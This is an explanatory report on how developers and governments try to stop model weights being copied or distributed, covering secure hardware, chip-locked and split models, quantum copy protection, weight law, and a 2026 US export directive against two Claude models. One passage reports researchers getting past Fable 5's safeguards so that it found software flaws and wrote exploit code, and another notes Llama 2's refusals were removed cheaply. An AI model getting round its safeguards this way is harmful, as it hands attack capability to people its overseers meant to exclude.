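Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) used secure hardware to get around Barak's theorem, and built what they believed was the first working system with a proof of virtual-black-box security.

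A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. To run a private model in one, the owner of the weights and the customer go through several steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends the customer the file. Anyone can copy this file, but it is useless without the key.
2. The customer's processor starts a protected virtual machine. The hardware encrypts its memory with a key that the operating system outside never receives.
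3. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This is called attestation.
4. The owner's key server checks the signature and confirms that the hash belongs to approved software, which has no command for exporting the weights.
5. The server sends the decryption key to the protected machine, which decrypts the weights and runs the model.

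Customers may also want proof that the owner's software won't leak their data, so Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* recommends attestation in both directions. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists model weight security as one of two main reasons for using this technology. According to NVIDIA, Google already offers its Gemini models on chips with these protections for use in customers' own data centers, including ones with no outside network connection.

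Confidential computing used to slow programs substantially, but it now slows large models only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 2 on Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested several newer models on Nvidia's B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| Hardware and task | Loss of speed | Tested by |
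|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, inference | Under about 10% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two Intel processors, inference | 12–24% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, inference | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| B200, inference, well configured | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, inference, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

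The large loss with standard software comes mainly from communication, because the arithmetic runs at full speed. Encrypting a command to the B200 adds about 12 microseconds. In one simulation, producing a token took about 181 commands and 2.4 times as long as usual. Bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but their best results are close to those that Chrapek's group at ETH Zurich got on older chips.

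The alternative is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It needs no trusted chip, but Chrapek and colleagues report that it is up to 10,000 times slower. At that rate, a model that normally writes 33 tokens a second would take about five minutes to write a single token.

None of these speed tests measured security. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, describes three kinds of weakness. Side channels reveal information indirectly, for instance through the timing of operations. AMD has closed one that allowed practical attacks on earlier systems, but others remain possible. The approved software may also have flaws that the hardware can't correct. Finally, someone with physical access to the machine and specialized equipment may be able to attack the chip or its memory directly.

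The last weakness matters most for copying. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), AMD and Intel both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the protection they promise, so users have to trust that the machine is kept somewhere secure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes similar exclusions for Nvidia's chips. Trusted execution is therefore well suited to protecting weights from a dishonest administrator at a reputable cloud company, but less suited to protecting them from a government that owns the building and can take the machine apart. Such a government would have to extract the weights only once to be able to copy them.

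### Models locked to a chip

Once a trusted execution environment has decrypted a model's weights, they would also work on other devices if someone copied them out. Some researchers instead try to make weights that give correct answers only on an authorized device.

*LLA* (2025) adjusts a finished model so that it works only if the chip shuffles certain intermediate values in an order set by a secret key. The developer can send the locked file openly because a chip without the key produces poor output. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) uses a device's fingerprint, which can come from tiny manufacturing differences that no factory can reproduce deliberately. During training, the model learns to answer correctly only when a signal derived from the fingerprint accompanies the input. In a test of sorting small pictures into ten categories, the model was right 94.13% of the time with the signal and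 6.02% without it, which is worse than guessing.

That was a small image model, and an untrained thief is easy to stop. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) discusses an earlier lock called HPNN. Other researchers recovered information about its key without reading the key from the device. Locks also interfere with legitimate changes. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), many are designed for weights that stay fixed, so they weaken when a customer fine-tunes the model. The paper proposes a lock designed to survive fine-tuning.

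A more drastic idea is to build the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) places this at the far end of a range of such methods. The customer then receives a chip that is about as hard to duplicate as any other advanced chip. But the developer can't correct a fault without making new chips, and somebody could still steal the developer's original file.

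### Models split among many machines

Another approach is to give each machine only part of the model. A large model can run as a chain, with the first machine computing the first few layers and passing the results to the next. If different people own the machines, no single owner needs to hold all the weights.

An attacker could collect every part of the model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining the network under new names. Suppose a network runs ten copies of a model, each split into ten parts, and an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines. If the network randomly reassigns machines each round, the attacker will probably have seen every part after about 300 rounds.

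Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, prevent this by changing the weights continually without changing what the model does. Let *V* be the last table of weights in one part and *U* the first table in the next. The two machines choose a random invertible matrix *T* and replace their tables with

*V′* = *VT* and *U′* = *T*⁻¹*U*

Since *TT*⁻¹ cancels out, *V′U′* = *VU*. The machines then discard *T* and repeat the process with a new matrix about every 30 seconds.

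Parts taken from different rounds don't fit together. Suppose *V* and *U* are single numbers, 3 and 4, so their product is 12. Multiplying *V* by 2 and dividing *U* by 2 gives 6 and 2, and then doing the same with 5 gives 30 and 0.4. The product is still 12 each time, but an attacker who combined the 6 from the second pair with the 0.4 from the third would get 2.4. In the example above, the attacker's chance of collecting a matching set within 300 rounds falls to about 2 in 10 trillion, by the researchers' formula.

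On a model with about a billion weights, the method increased response time by 3% and memory use by 10%. When the researchers stitched together parts of the model from different times, the result performed about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a comparable model from scratch.

If the 60% figure held for a $400 million training run, a thief with every part would still have to spend $240 million. That would stop almost any individual, but a government might find the 40% saving worthwhile. The figure may not hold at that scale, because the experiments used small models and simulated the whole network on one machine. The method also assumes that most participants are honest.

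Long and colleagues point out a more serious drawback, which is that nobody can easily inspect a model or switch it off if nobody has all of it. A developer that hosts a model alone can withdraw it, but a split model might be as hard to withdraw as one with public weights, even though its own weights are secret.

### Quantum copy protection

All these methods protect ordinary bits, which computers can always copy. Quantum information is different. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩ or in a combination of the two called a superposition. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit. It would turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must act on each part of a superposition separately. Given the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it would therefore produce

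(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

Two genuine copies would instead be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

The two results differ, so no such machine can exist. This is the no-cloning theorem. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the superposition.

Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, asked whether a seller could supply a program as a quantum state that the buyer can run but not copy, an idea he first proposed in 2009. This can't work for a function that the buyer can learn from its inputs and outputs, because the buyer could then write an ordinary program for it. Aaronson proved that it is possible for every other function, but his proof assumes that everyone has access to a quantum "oracle", an imaginary device that people can use but not look inside. Without the oracle, he could offer candidate schemes only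 for programs that recognize a single password.

Later research found limits like those on obfuscation. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, some programs can't be protected in the real world even though nobody can learn them from their outputs. Researchers have had more success with particular cryptographic functions. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) extended copy protection to more classes of them, and *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026) removed one of the assumptions behind an earlier result. That result still depends on a quantum form of indistinguishability obfuscation. *More is Less* (2026) shows that when a seller issues many copies, buyers who pool *k* of them can't make *k* + 1, though again the proof uses an oracle.

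Quantum copy protection can't help today's AI models. Their weights are ordinary bits, and storing and running them as a protected quantum program would require a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. Even with such a computer, a language model would be a poor candidate, because a buyer can learn much of what the model does from its answers, as distillation shows, and copy protection doesn't prevent that.

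### Can anyone prove that a copy is gone?

A company can't prove that it has deleted a model's weights the way it can prove that it has returned a borrowed machine. It could send the same messages and test results after hiding one copy as after deleting them all. An inspector can watch staff erase a particular disk, or make a device of known size fill its whole memory with random data, but neither test reveals a copy kept elsewhere. Even an honest owner may overlook a copy, as OpenAI did for several days when it shut down its research models in July 2026.

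If a model's weights have only ever left the owner's control in encrypted form, the owner can make the encrypted copies unusable by destroying the key, without having to find them all. This fails if anyone has already extracted the weights or the key.

Quantum information lets a recipient prove that they have deleted data, at least if the data is encrypted. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to a locked safe, which the recipient can return unopened. The sender encodes random bits in qubits and chooses which of two kinds of measurement will reveal each bit. The wrong measurement gives a random result and destroys the bit. The qubits that use one kind of measurement hold information needed to decrypt the message, and those that use the other serve as checks. The recipient doesn't know which are which.

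To prove deletion, the recipient measures every qubit in the way that suits the checks and reports the results. This destroys the information needed for decryption, so the message stays secret even if the recipient later gets the key. A recipient who had already measured every qubit the other way, to keep that information, would pass each check only half the time. The chance of passing 100 checks would be about 1 in 10³⁰.

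Other researchers have since made the idea stronger and easier to use. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) extends it to many kinds of encryption and guarantees that even unlimited computing power won't recover the data after deletion. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) lets a customer with only an ordinary computer store data on a quantum server, check whether the server has leaked it, and later verify its deletion. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) addresses the storage demands of earlier schemes, which can need far more space than the message itself.

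Such a scheme could one day suit a backup that nobody needs to open. It would be much less useful for a model that is running, because a company that has decrypted the weights to run them has ordinary bits again and can copy them before proving that it deleted the encrypted version. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) suggests a way around this, in which the server computes on encrypted data and can still prove afterwards that it deleted them. That would require both the extra computation of homomorphic encryption and a large quantum computer.

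## Which legal powers reach model weights and access to models?

Neither encryption nor special hardware can fully stop people from copying a model, so developers and governments also use the law. Some laws govern copies of a model by setting who may keep its weights, publish them or send them abroad. Others govern access to a model that stays on its developer's machines. In June 2026 the US government used a law written mainly for copies to cut off access, which started a dispute over the law's scope.

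### Trade secrets and copyright

Weights that a developer keeps private are probably a trade secret. US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't have it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. The owner can sue anyone who gets it through theft, bribery or a breach of confidence, and anyone who uses it when they know or should know it was stolen. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

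Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. If a thief posts them online and thousands of people download them, the owner can still sue the thief but will struggle to stop everyone else. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the protection immediately.

Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, so it may not help much against distillation. The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor used a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a company's public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could ask for a quote, because nobody could have gathered so many by hand. A court might take the same view of a distiller that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts.

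Copyright would be more useful to developers because it survives publication, but nobody knows whether it covers weights. US copyright protects only works with a human author, and in 2025 an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine can't be an author. Training software sets the weights, and no engineer chooses them individually. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data, the architecture and the training method, much as a photographer chooses a scene and leaves the rest to the camera. But an engineer can't predict the value of a particular weight the way a photographer can roughly predict how a picture will look, which weakens the reply.

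Whether model weights are protected by copyright affects whom a license can bind. Meta's license for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta can enforce this requirement against anyone who has the weights if it owns a copyright in them. Otherwise, the license is only a contract, which doesn't bind someone who got the file from a friend and never agreed to the terms. Meta relied on copyright when it sent takedown notices over the leaked LLaMA weights in 2023. The removals that followed don't show that the claim was sound, since websites usually comply with such notices without judging them.

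Other people's copyrights might also restrict the weights, if a model has memorized their work. In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions on this within a week. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used in its training, because its weights don't store them. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they could output. By the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter could object to the distribution of a weights file even if nobody asked the model for the song.

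### The rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department put model weights on its list of controlled exports for the first time. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, applied to "certain advanced closed-weight" models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule required a license to export covered weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would refuse applications by default.

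That was a high threshold. By the 6*ND* formula, Kimi K3 would reach it only after training on about 160 trillion tokens.

The rule exempted published weights, as US export regulations generally do for published technology. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would have achieved little. A developer might therefore have been refused permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil but still been free to post them online for anyone. This looks absurd as security policy, but it avoided the free speech questions that a ban on publication would have raised.

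The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal it until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the entry for weights from the control list.

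The new rule deals with remote access to chips. A seller needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS attached this condition to the export of the chips, which physically cross borders, so it didn't have to treat remote use as an export.

Since then, unpublished weights have had no entry of their own. They presumably still fall under the general restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and some military uses. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and stays private unless someone discloses it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had used such letters fairly regularly to stop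 sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked many requests related to hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

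Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the former White House adviser David Sacks claimed that the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

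On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

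Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking the people who log in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests come from other companies' software, which may pass on the work of foreign employees or customers without identifying them.

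Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is correct, the order did little to keep that ability from foreigners, since Moonshot AI generally publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

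The shutdown also cut off users the government had no reason to fear. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, which let the organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

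On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. "A license is no longer required," he wrote in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Mythos 5 remained available only to selected organizations, as before the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a large amount of computing power for testing and research.

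The directive worked quickly because Anthropic held the weights, so it could remove the model from every country within hours and restore it just as easily. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them, and a letter to Anthropic would not have affected their copies. Hosting a model therefore gives the government, as well as the developer, a way to switch it off. Whether that is reassuring depends on how carefully officials use the power, and in this case they gave Anthropic no detailed reasons in writing.

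### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets them out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute provides for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

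The first is an odd basis for a ban on users from every country, including close allies. The second requires, by statute, consultation between agencies and public notice. Four members of Congress asked the department on 18 June whether it had followed these steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

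A more basic objection is that it isn't obvious anything was exported. Under the regulations, an export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". A person who uses Fable 5 in Toronto sends a prompt and receives text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the host's servers.

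BIS had long treated cloud services this way. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Critics of the directive argue that Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. The vote gives their argument some support, but a vote in one house is weak evidence of what an older law means, since legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) noted that the bill was still before Congress at the end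 of July.

The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, training a similar model on Claude's answers, so that access would give it some of what the weights would. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Decompiling object code can recover something like the source code, yet the regulations don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. So a technology should not count as released merely because someone could extract it with a lot of work.

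The comparison is of limited use, since sending object code abroad can still be an export and the exception therefore helps only with foreigners inside the country. For users abroad, the better argument is that the model never leaves the country. Distillation seems even further from a release than decompilation, because it produces a different model with different weights. That legal distinction may not do much to reassure someone worried about what the new model can do.

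Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control. Weights are the clearest case, and giving them to a foreign employee is probably a release. Some of the model's answers might also count, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a hacking tool. The third is any use of the model, and controlling that has the least support in existing law. The directive took this approach, since it named the two models and no particular kind of answer. To justify it, the government would have to argue that the filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers from reaching foreigners.

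The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Fable 5 might qualify for the exception for published software because it was so widely available. But this conflicts with opponents' stronger argument, that customers never received the model. If they never received it, Anthropic can hardly have published it to them.

Other legal routes would also have had problems. US sanctions can cover cloud services, but the statute behind many of them protects "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers fall into that category. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Other developers would then know whether the rule applied to them.

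Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its product depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers, and also raised the point about informational materials. The government withdrew the directive a week later, which left little for the court to cancel.

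Companies may therefore follow the government's wishes without a clear ruling on whether they have to. On the day of the partial restoration, another developer announced that at the government's request it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate with a supposedly voluntary system of testing before release.

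### Are weights speech?

A US law against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Three older cases about software would shape the argument.

The first grew out of the 1990s controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and provided too little court oversight. *Bernstein* did not settle the matter, though some people cite it as if it did. The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which canceled the ruling's force as precedent, and the government loosened its rules before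 a new decision.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs online for students. The judges added that courts could consider what code does as well as what it expresses.

That qualification decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeal by the magazine that had published DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. The court accepted that DeCSS was speech but upheld the ban on it because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films, regardless of any ideas its code might convey.

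Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. A programmer can learn how DeCSS works by reading its code, but nobody can understand Kimi K3 by reading its 2.8 trillion weights. In a 2024 essay, Rozenshtein argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, since people neither write them nor use them to communicate with each other. Denying a general right still leaves room for exceptions. For example, a law against models that criticize the president would plainly be aimed at ideas.

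Some arguments favor treating the publication of model weights as speech. Interpretability researchers study weights and learn from them, and a scientist who publishes a model may regard the weights as the main result of the work. The Supreme Court has also treated the sale of plain data about doctors' prescriptions as speech. These arguments could win some protection for publication, but after *Corley* they probably wouldn't defeat a carefully written law about what a model can do.

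A licensing system is harder to defend than a penalty because it stops people from publishing before anyone has shown they did something wrong. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that any system for licensing weights should include speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Courts have long required such protections when officials license films or demonstrations, typically clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. If the June directive had been a ban on publication, it would have done badly on all three. It applied "until further notice" and set no conditions for ending it.

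Courts distrust bans on speech before publication partly because the government can usually punish harmful speech afterwards. This reasoning applies less well to model weights, because punishing the developer doesn't remove the copies. A mistaken refusal delays publication by some months, but a mistaken approval can't be undone, so a government has good reason to want a decision before release. The standards should still be clear and the decisions prompt, because vague standards or long delays would also hold back harmless models.

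### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act applies to providers, European or foreign, that put a model on the European market, whether customers download the weights or use the model on the provider's machines. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

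Open models are exempt from the first two duties if their license lets anyone use, change and share them and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a license that bans commercial use or excludes very large companies doesn't qualify, so Meta's 700-million-user condition would apparently rule out its Llama models.

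The exemption ends when a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned US rule. By the 6*ND* formula, Kimi K3 would pass the Act's threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, and some recent models were trained on twice as many. Above the threshold, a provider must test its model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, although the last duty has little effect once anyone can download the weights.

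Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could work on a hosted model much as the June directive did, at least within Europe, but the provider of an open model could only stop offering the file.

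The Act also has little hold over most people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing the refusals from Llama 2 cost less than $200, so a person who does this to a large model comes nowhere near the limit. (Other laws may still apply to what they do with it.)

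China has no general AI law yet, and its main rules concern access to models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have been responsible for what it produces, including its political content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated material.

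These rules don't apply to research or internal use that isn't offered to the public. A Chinese factory can download an open model and run it for its own engineers without registering it, but a company that turns the same file into a public chatbot has to comply. Under official guidance from 2024, companies that build public services on someone else's model were also supposed to choose one that the authorities had registered, which discouraged them from using foreign open models.

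China requires companies to get government permission before exporting technologies on a control list, which includes some kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend content to individual users. It is unclear how the list applies to a language model that a company publishes for everyone. So far it has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing many of the world's most capable open-weight models.

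## Where can distribution still be restricted?

A rule against distributing a model works only if a government can enforce it. Before release, the government may have to restrain only one company, but a week later it may have to restrain thousands of people in dozens of countries. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, which are steps that many users depend on and few companies control.

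The table follows a model from training to use. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Point of control | Who must comply | How people would evade it | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Chipmakers, resellers, large data centers | Smuggling, front companies, renting abroad | Months, perhaps a year or two |
| The decision to release | A handful of developers | Publishing from another country, leaks | Everything, until somebody else publishes an equal |
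| Staged release | The developer and its early users | A leak by one early user | Weeks or months for defenders |
| Download sites | A few companies | File sharing, renamed or altered files | Fewer casual users |
| Cloud hosts | Dozens of companies | Foreign hosts, owned hardware, smaller models | Fewer users of the largest models |
| Purchasing | Agencies, contractors, businesses | A supplier that doesn't mention the model | Less dependence on a foreign supplier |
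| Chips for running a copy | As for training | A handful of smuggled or rented chips | Limits on large-scale use |

### Before the weights are out

Distribution is easiest to restrict before a model is released, because few companies can train a frontier model and there are no public copies to take down. But a government can only stop the developers within its reach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for when to publish a model, so one company can freely release a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

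NTIA's 2024 *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out three broad options for the US government. The government could restrict weights, for example through publication bans, export controls or compulsory staged release. Alternatively, it could monitor the models and prepare to act later, or it could accept or even promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it thought the evidence did not yet justify restrictions.

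NTIA warned that the risks would persist if other capable countries kept publishing models, and by 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese. It also noted that a size threshold can miss serious harm. The image generators that people use to make child sexual abuse material had far fewer than the 10 billion parameters needed to meet its definition of a "dual-use" model.

In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually as it learns what the model can do. Toh and Jain propose a version in which regulators decide who may use what:

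- Anyone could download small models meant for teaching.
- Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, with tighter rules as capability rises.
- Only vetted organizations could use frontier models, and nobody could download them.

A model would go into the highest tier warranted by its capability, autonomy, field of use, or purpose and safety record. A company couldn't get a lower tier by calling a powerful model educational. A fairly modest model might still be placed near the top if it could acquire resources and start other agents. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to assign the tiers, because developers would otherwise rate their own models and legal thresholds are slow and coarse.

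The middle tier is the weak part of this plan because it allows "gated downloads", in which registered users receive the weights. LLaMA leaked within about a week under much the same arrangement. With registration, the developer knows who first received the file, which may deter some people from leaking it, but the developer can't recall copies that have leaked.

### Download sites and cloud hosts

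Hugging Face can remove a model from its site in minutes. It can also block exact re-uploads by comparing hashes, but changing a single weight gives the file a new hash, and the altered model works just as well. Users can instead get the model through BitTorrent or from a site in another country. A takedown therefore mostly stops people who don't try very hard to find the model, which is useful if the main worry is a lone novice.

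Cloud hosts have more power over the largest models, which few people can run on their own hardware. A host can refuse to offer a particular model, but it can't easily tell what a customer runs on a rented machine. Trusted execution environments make this harder, because the encryption that protects a developer's weights from a cloud company would also hide a banned model.

This control also weakens with time. Within about a year, a single home graphics card may be able to run a model as capable as one that needs a data center today, according to Epoch AI's finding.

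### What governments and businesses buy

Purchasing rules are easy to enforce against organizations that have contracts, auditors and something to lose. They do nothing about criminals.

Restrictions on using Chinese models are mainly meant to avoid dependence. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compared Chinese open models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees expect models to be harder to trace than network equipment, since somebody can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the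 models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. Replacing a model doesn't involve removing equipment from towers, although the committees say it can take months of work. A company that has downloaded the weights also keeps them if the supplier cuts it off, whereas network equipment needs parts and service. The company would still lose access to later versions, and the committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

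### Chips

Chips are physical objects that customs officers can hold, and few companies can make the best ones, so the US government has put more effort into controlling chips than model weights. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that until November, Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them in other countries. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies.

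The remote-access rule of 19 November was meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Evasion seems to have been extensive. A 2026 commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. If the figure is right and an eight-chip server costs $500,000, that would be enough for 20,000 servers, each able to run Kimi K3.

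Those servers would contain 160,000 chips, which is within the range developers use to train leading models. But the chips must be in one place, or at least closely connected, for training, and chips that arrive in small batches through many smugglers are hard to combine. Running an existing model takes only eight chips. Chip controls therefore slow the training of new models much more than they prevent people from using existing ones.

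### The comparison with nuclear material

People who want stricter control of AI often point to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have after eighty years. Much of that success depends on the fact that plutonium and enriched uranium can be counted. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb. Its inspectors check a plant's books with a simple sum:

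missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a thief takes 8 kilograms of material from a plant, an inventory check can reveal the loss, within the limits of measurement. Copying a model's weights leaves the owner's stock unchanged, so the same kind of check would find nothing missing, however many copies had been taken.

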